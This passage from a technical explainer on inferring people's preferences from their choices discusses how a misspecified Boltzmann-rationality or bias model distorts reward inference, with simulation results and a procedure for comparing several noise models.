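After a few choices, this observer will be overconfident, like those in the simulations. As data accumulate, though, it settles on a preference of 0.2 points for tea, because a β of 5 and a gap of 0.2 also give a 73% chance of choosing tea. The observer gets the direction of the preference right but infers only a fifth of its true strength.

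Now suppose the observer's list contains only three possibilities: tea is better by 1 point, coffee is better by 1 point, or the person is indifferent. With β = 5, someone who prefers tea by 1 point would choose coffee less than 1% of the time, but this person chooses it 27% of the time. Indifference fits much better, so the observer becomes more certain of it with every hundred choices. Unlimited data therefore make up for a wrong β only if the list includes rewards on the scale needed to compensate, and even then the data don't reveal the correct β.

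### When the wrong model costs more than the bias

Chan and colleagues measured how much damage the usual Boltzmann assumption does when people have strong biases, which the theorems give little indication of. They used 20 randomly generated tasks, each with 10 states, two actions and 64 possible reward functions. They simulated people with different biases and calculated the observer's exact posterior from up to 30 steps of behaviour. They scored the observer by log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the true reward function. Lower is better, and an observer who kept the prior would score ln 64, or 4.16.

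Using the wrong model of a person's irrationality harmed the observer's inferences more than the irrationality itself did. When the observer knew the type and strength of the bias, the results differed fairly little between biased people. When the observer treated all of them as Boltzmann-rational with β = 10, the results were much worse, and sometimes worse than keeping the prior.

In one example, a grid has a small reward at the bottom and a larger one at the top. A myopic person goes to the bottom because they plan no more than four steps ahead and never consider the larger reward. An observer who assumes Boltzmann choice concludes that the bottom reward is worth nearly as much as the top one, or more.

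Two features of the test probably made the damage look larger. Log loss penalises confident mistakes heavily. An observer who gives the true reward function a probability of one in 1,000 scores 6.9, even if the reward function they favour would lead to nearly the same behaviour. Chan and colleagues also fixed β at 10, a high value that makes mistakes unlikely under the model. In Ghosal and colleagues' later simulations, fitting β recovered much of the loss for myopic people, though not for optimists. Some of the harm may therefore have come from the value of β rather than the Boltzmann model itself.

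A known bias can also help the observer, as it did with the optimist near the hole. In the random tasks of Chan and colleagues, every bias except loss aversion made the person's behaviour more informative than perfectly rational behaviour, at least at some strength. Strong optimism was the most informative, and Boltzmann noise also helped.

A driving simulation showed the same effect. The driver wanted to merge into another lane, and the observer had to work out which of four weights the driver gave to maintaining speed.

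| How far ahead the driver planned | Log loss | Typical probability of the right weight |
|---|---|---|
| 3 steps | 0.690 | 50% |
| 5 steps | 0.824 | 44% |
| 7 steps | 1.383 | 25% |

The most far-sighted driver merged between two cars whatever weight it put on speed, so the observer learned almost nothing and stayed at the prior of 25%. The short-sighted drivers swerved off the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed. In this test the observer knew exactly how far ahead each driver planned, which no observer of real drivers would know.

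An approximate model can still be useful. In many of the random tasks, assuming the right type of bias with the wrong strength gave better results than assuming Boltzmann choice. Confusing steep discounting with a short planning horizon, which are both kinds of myopia, also did less harm than ignoring myopia. An observer who suspects a bias should therefore include a rough model of it among the candidates, even without good evidence about its strength.

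### Testing a conclusion against several models

Since the observer rarely knows which noise model is right, they should find out how much the answer changes between plausible ones:

1. Fit several models to part of the data. A reasonable set would include a fixed error rate, a Boltzmann model, a mixture of the two, and a model of any bias that the observer suspects.
2. Use each model to predict the rest of the data, and compare the log loss. It is best to hold out whole situations rather than more choices of the same kind.
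3. Discard the models that predict clearly worse than the others.
4. Answer the original question with each of the remaining models, and report the range of answers.

Predictive accuracy is not always enough to choose between models, because Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem implies that models with opposite goals can predict equally well. The candidates should therefore include only goals and planners that are plausible on other grounds.

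The observer should also vary other uncertain assumptions, including the options the person considered. Skalse and Abate's theorems are a reason to vary the discount factor and the transition probabilities whenever the reward function is very flexible. The prior over rewards can matter too. In simulated tasks with three players, *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) found that the prior on how rational the players were barely affected its two methods. But both performed poorly when the prior over rewards was too narrow or too broad, and with a nearly uniform prior, their estimates of the players' own rewards were no better than random guesses. One of the methods worked about equally well for β values from 0.05 to 0.5.

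Simulated data can show in advance which errors in the noise model would be serious. The observer generates choices from one model, analyses them with another, and checks whether the analysis recovers the known goal. In an extreme version of this test, *MAVRL* generates comparisons at a β of 0.01 but analyses them as if β were 5, and generates demonstrations at a β of 0.1 but analyses them as if β were 10. It tests these errors separately and then together, which helps to show which kind of feedback needs the most careful calibration.

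The table shows the procedure applied to the person who took the best option 19 times and the worthless one once, and compares three models fitted to that record. In the mixture model, the person picks at random 7.5% of the time and otherwise follows the Boltzmann rule with β = 5, though higher values of β would fit about equally well.

| Model | Chance of taking the best of 10, 9 and 0 | Chance of taking the better of 10 and 9.8 |
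|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann, β = 0.40 | 59% | 52% |
| Fixed error rate of 5% | 95% | 95% |
| Mixture | 94% | 71% |

If the person also takes the best option in the next five choices, the observer can soon discard the pure Boltzmann model, because that result is about ten times as probable under either of the other two models. Those two make similar predictions for choices like the ones already observed, but different predictions for choices between nearly equal options. The observer can therefore report that the person takes the best option about 95% of the time when the options differ by at least a point, and between 71% and 95% when they differ by 0.2. To narrow the second range, the observer should ask for more choices between nearly equal options.
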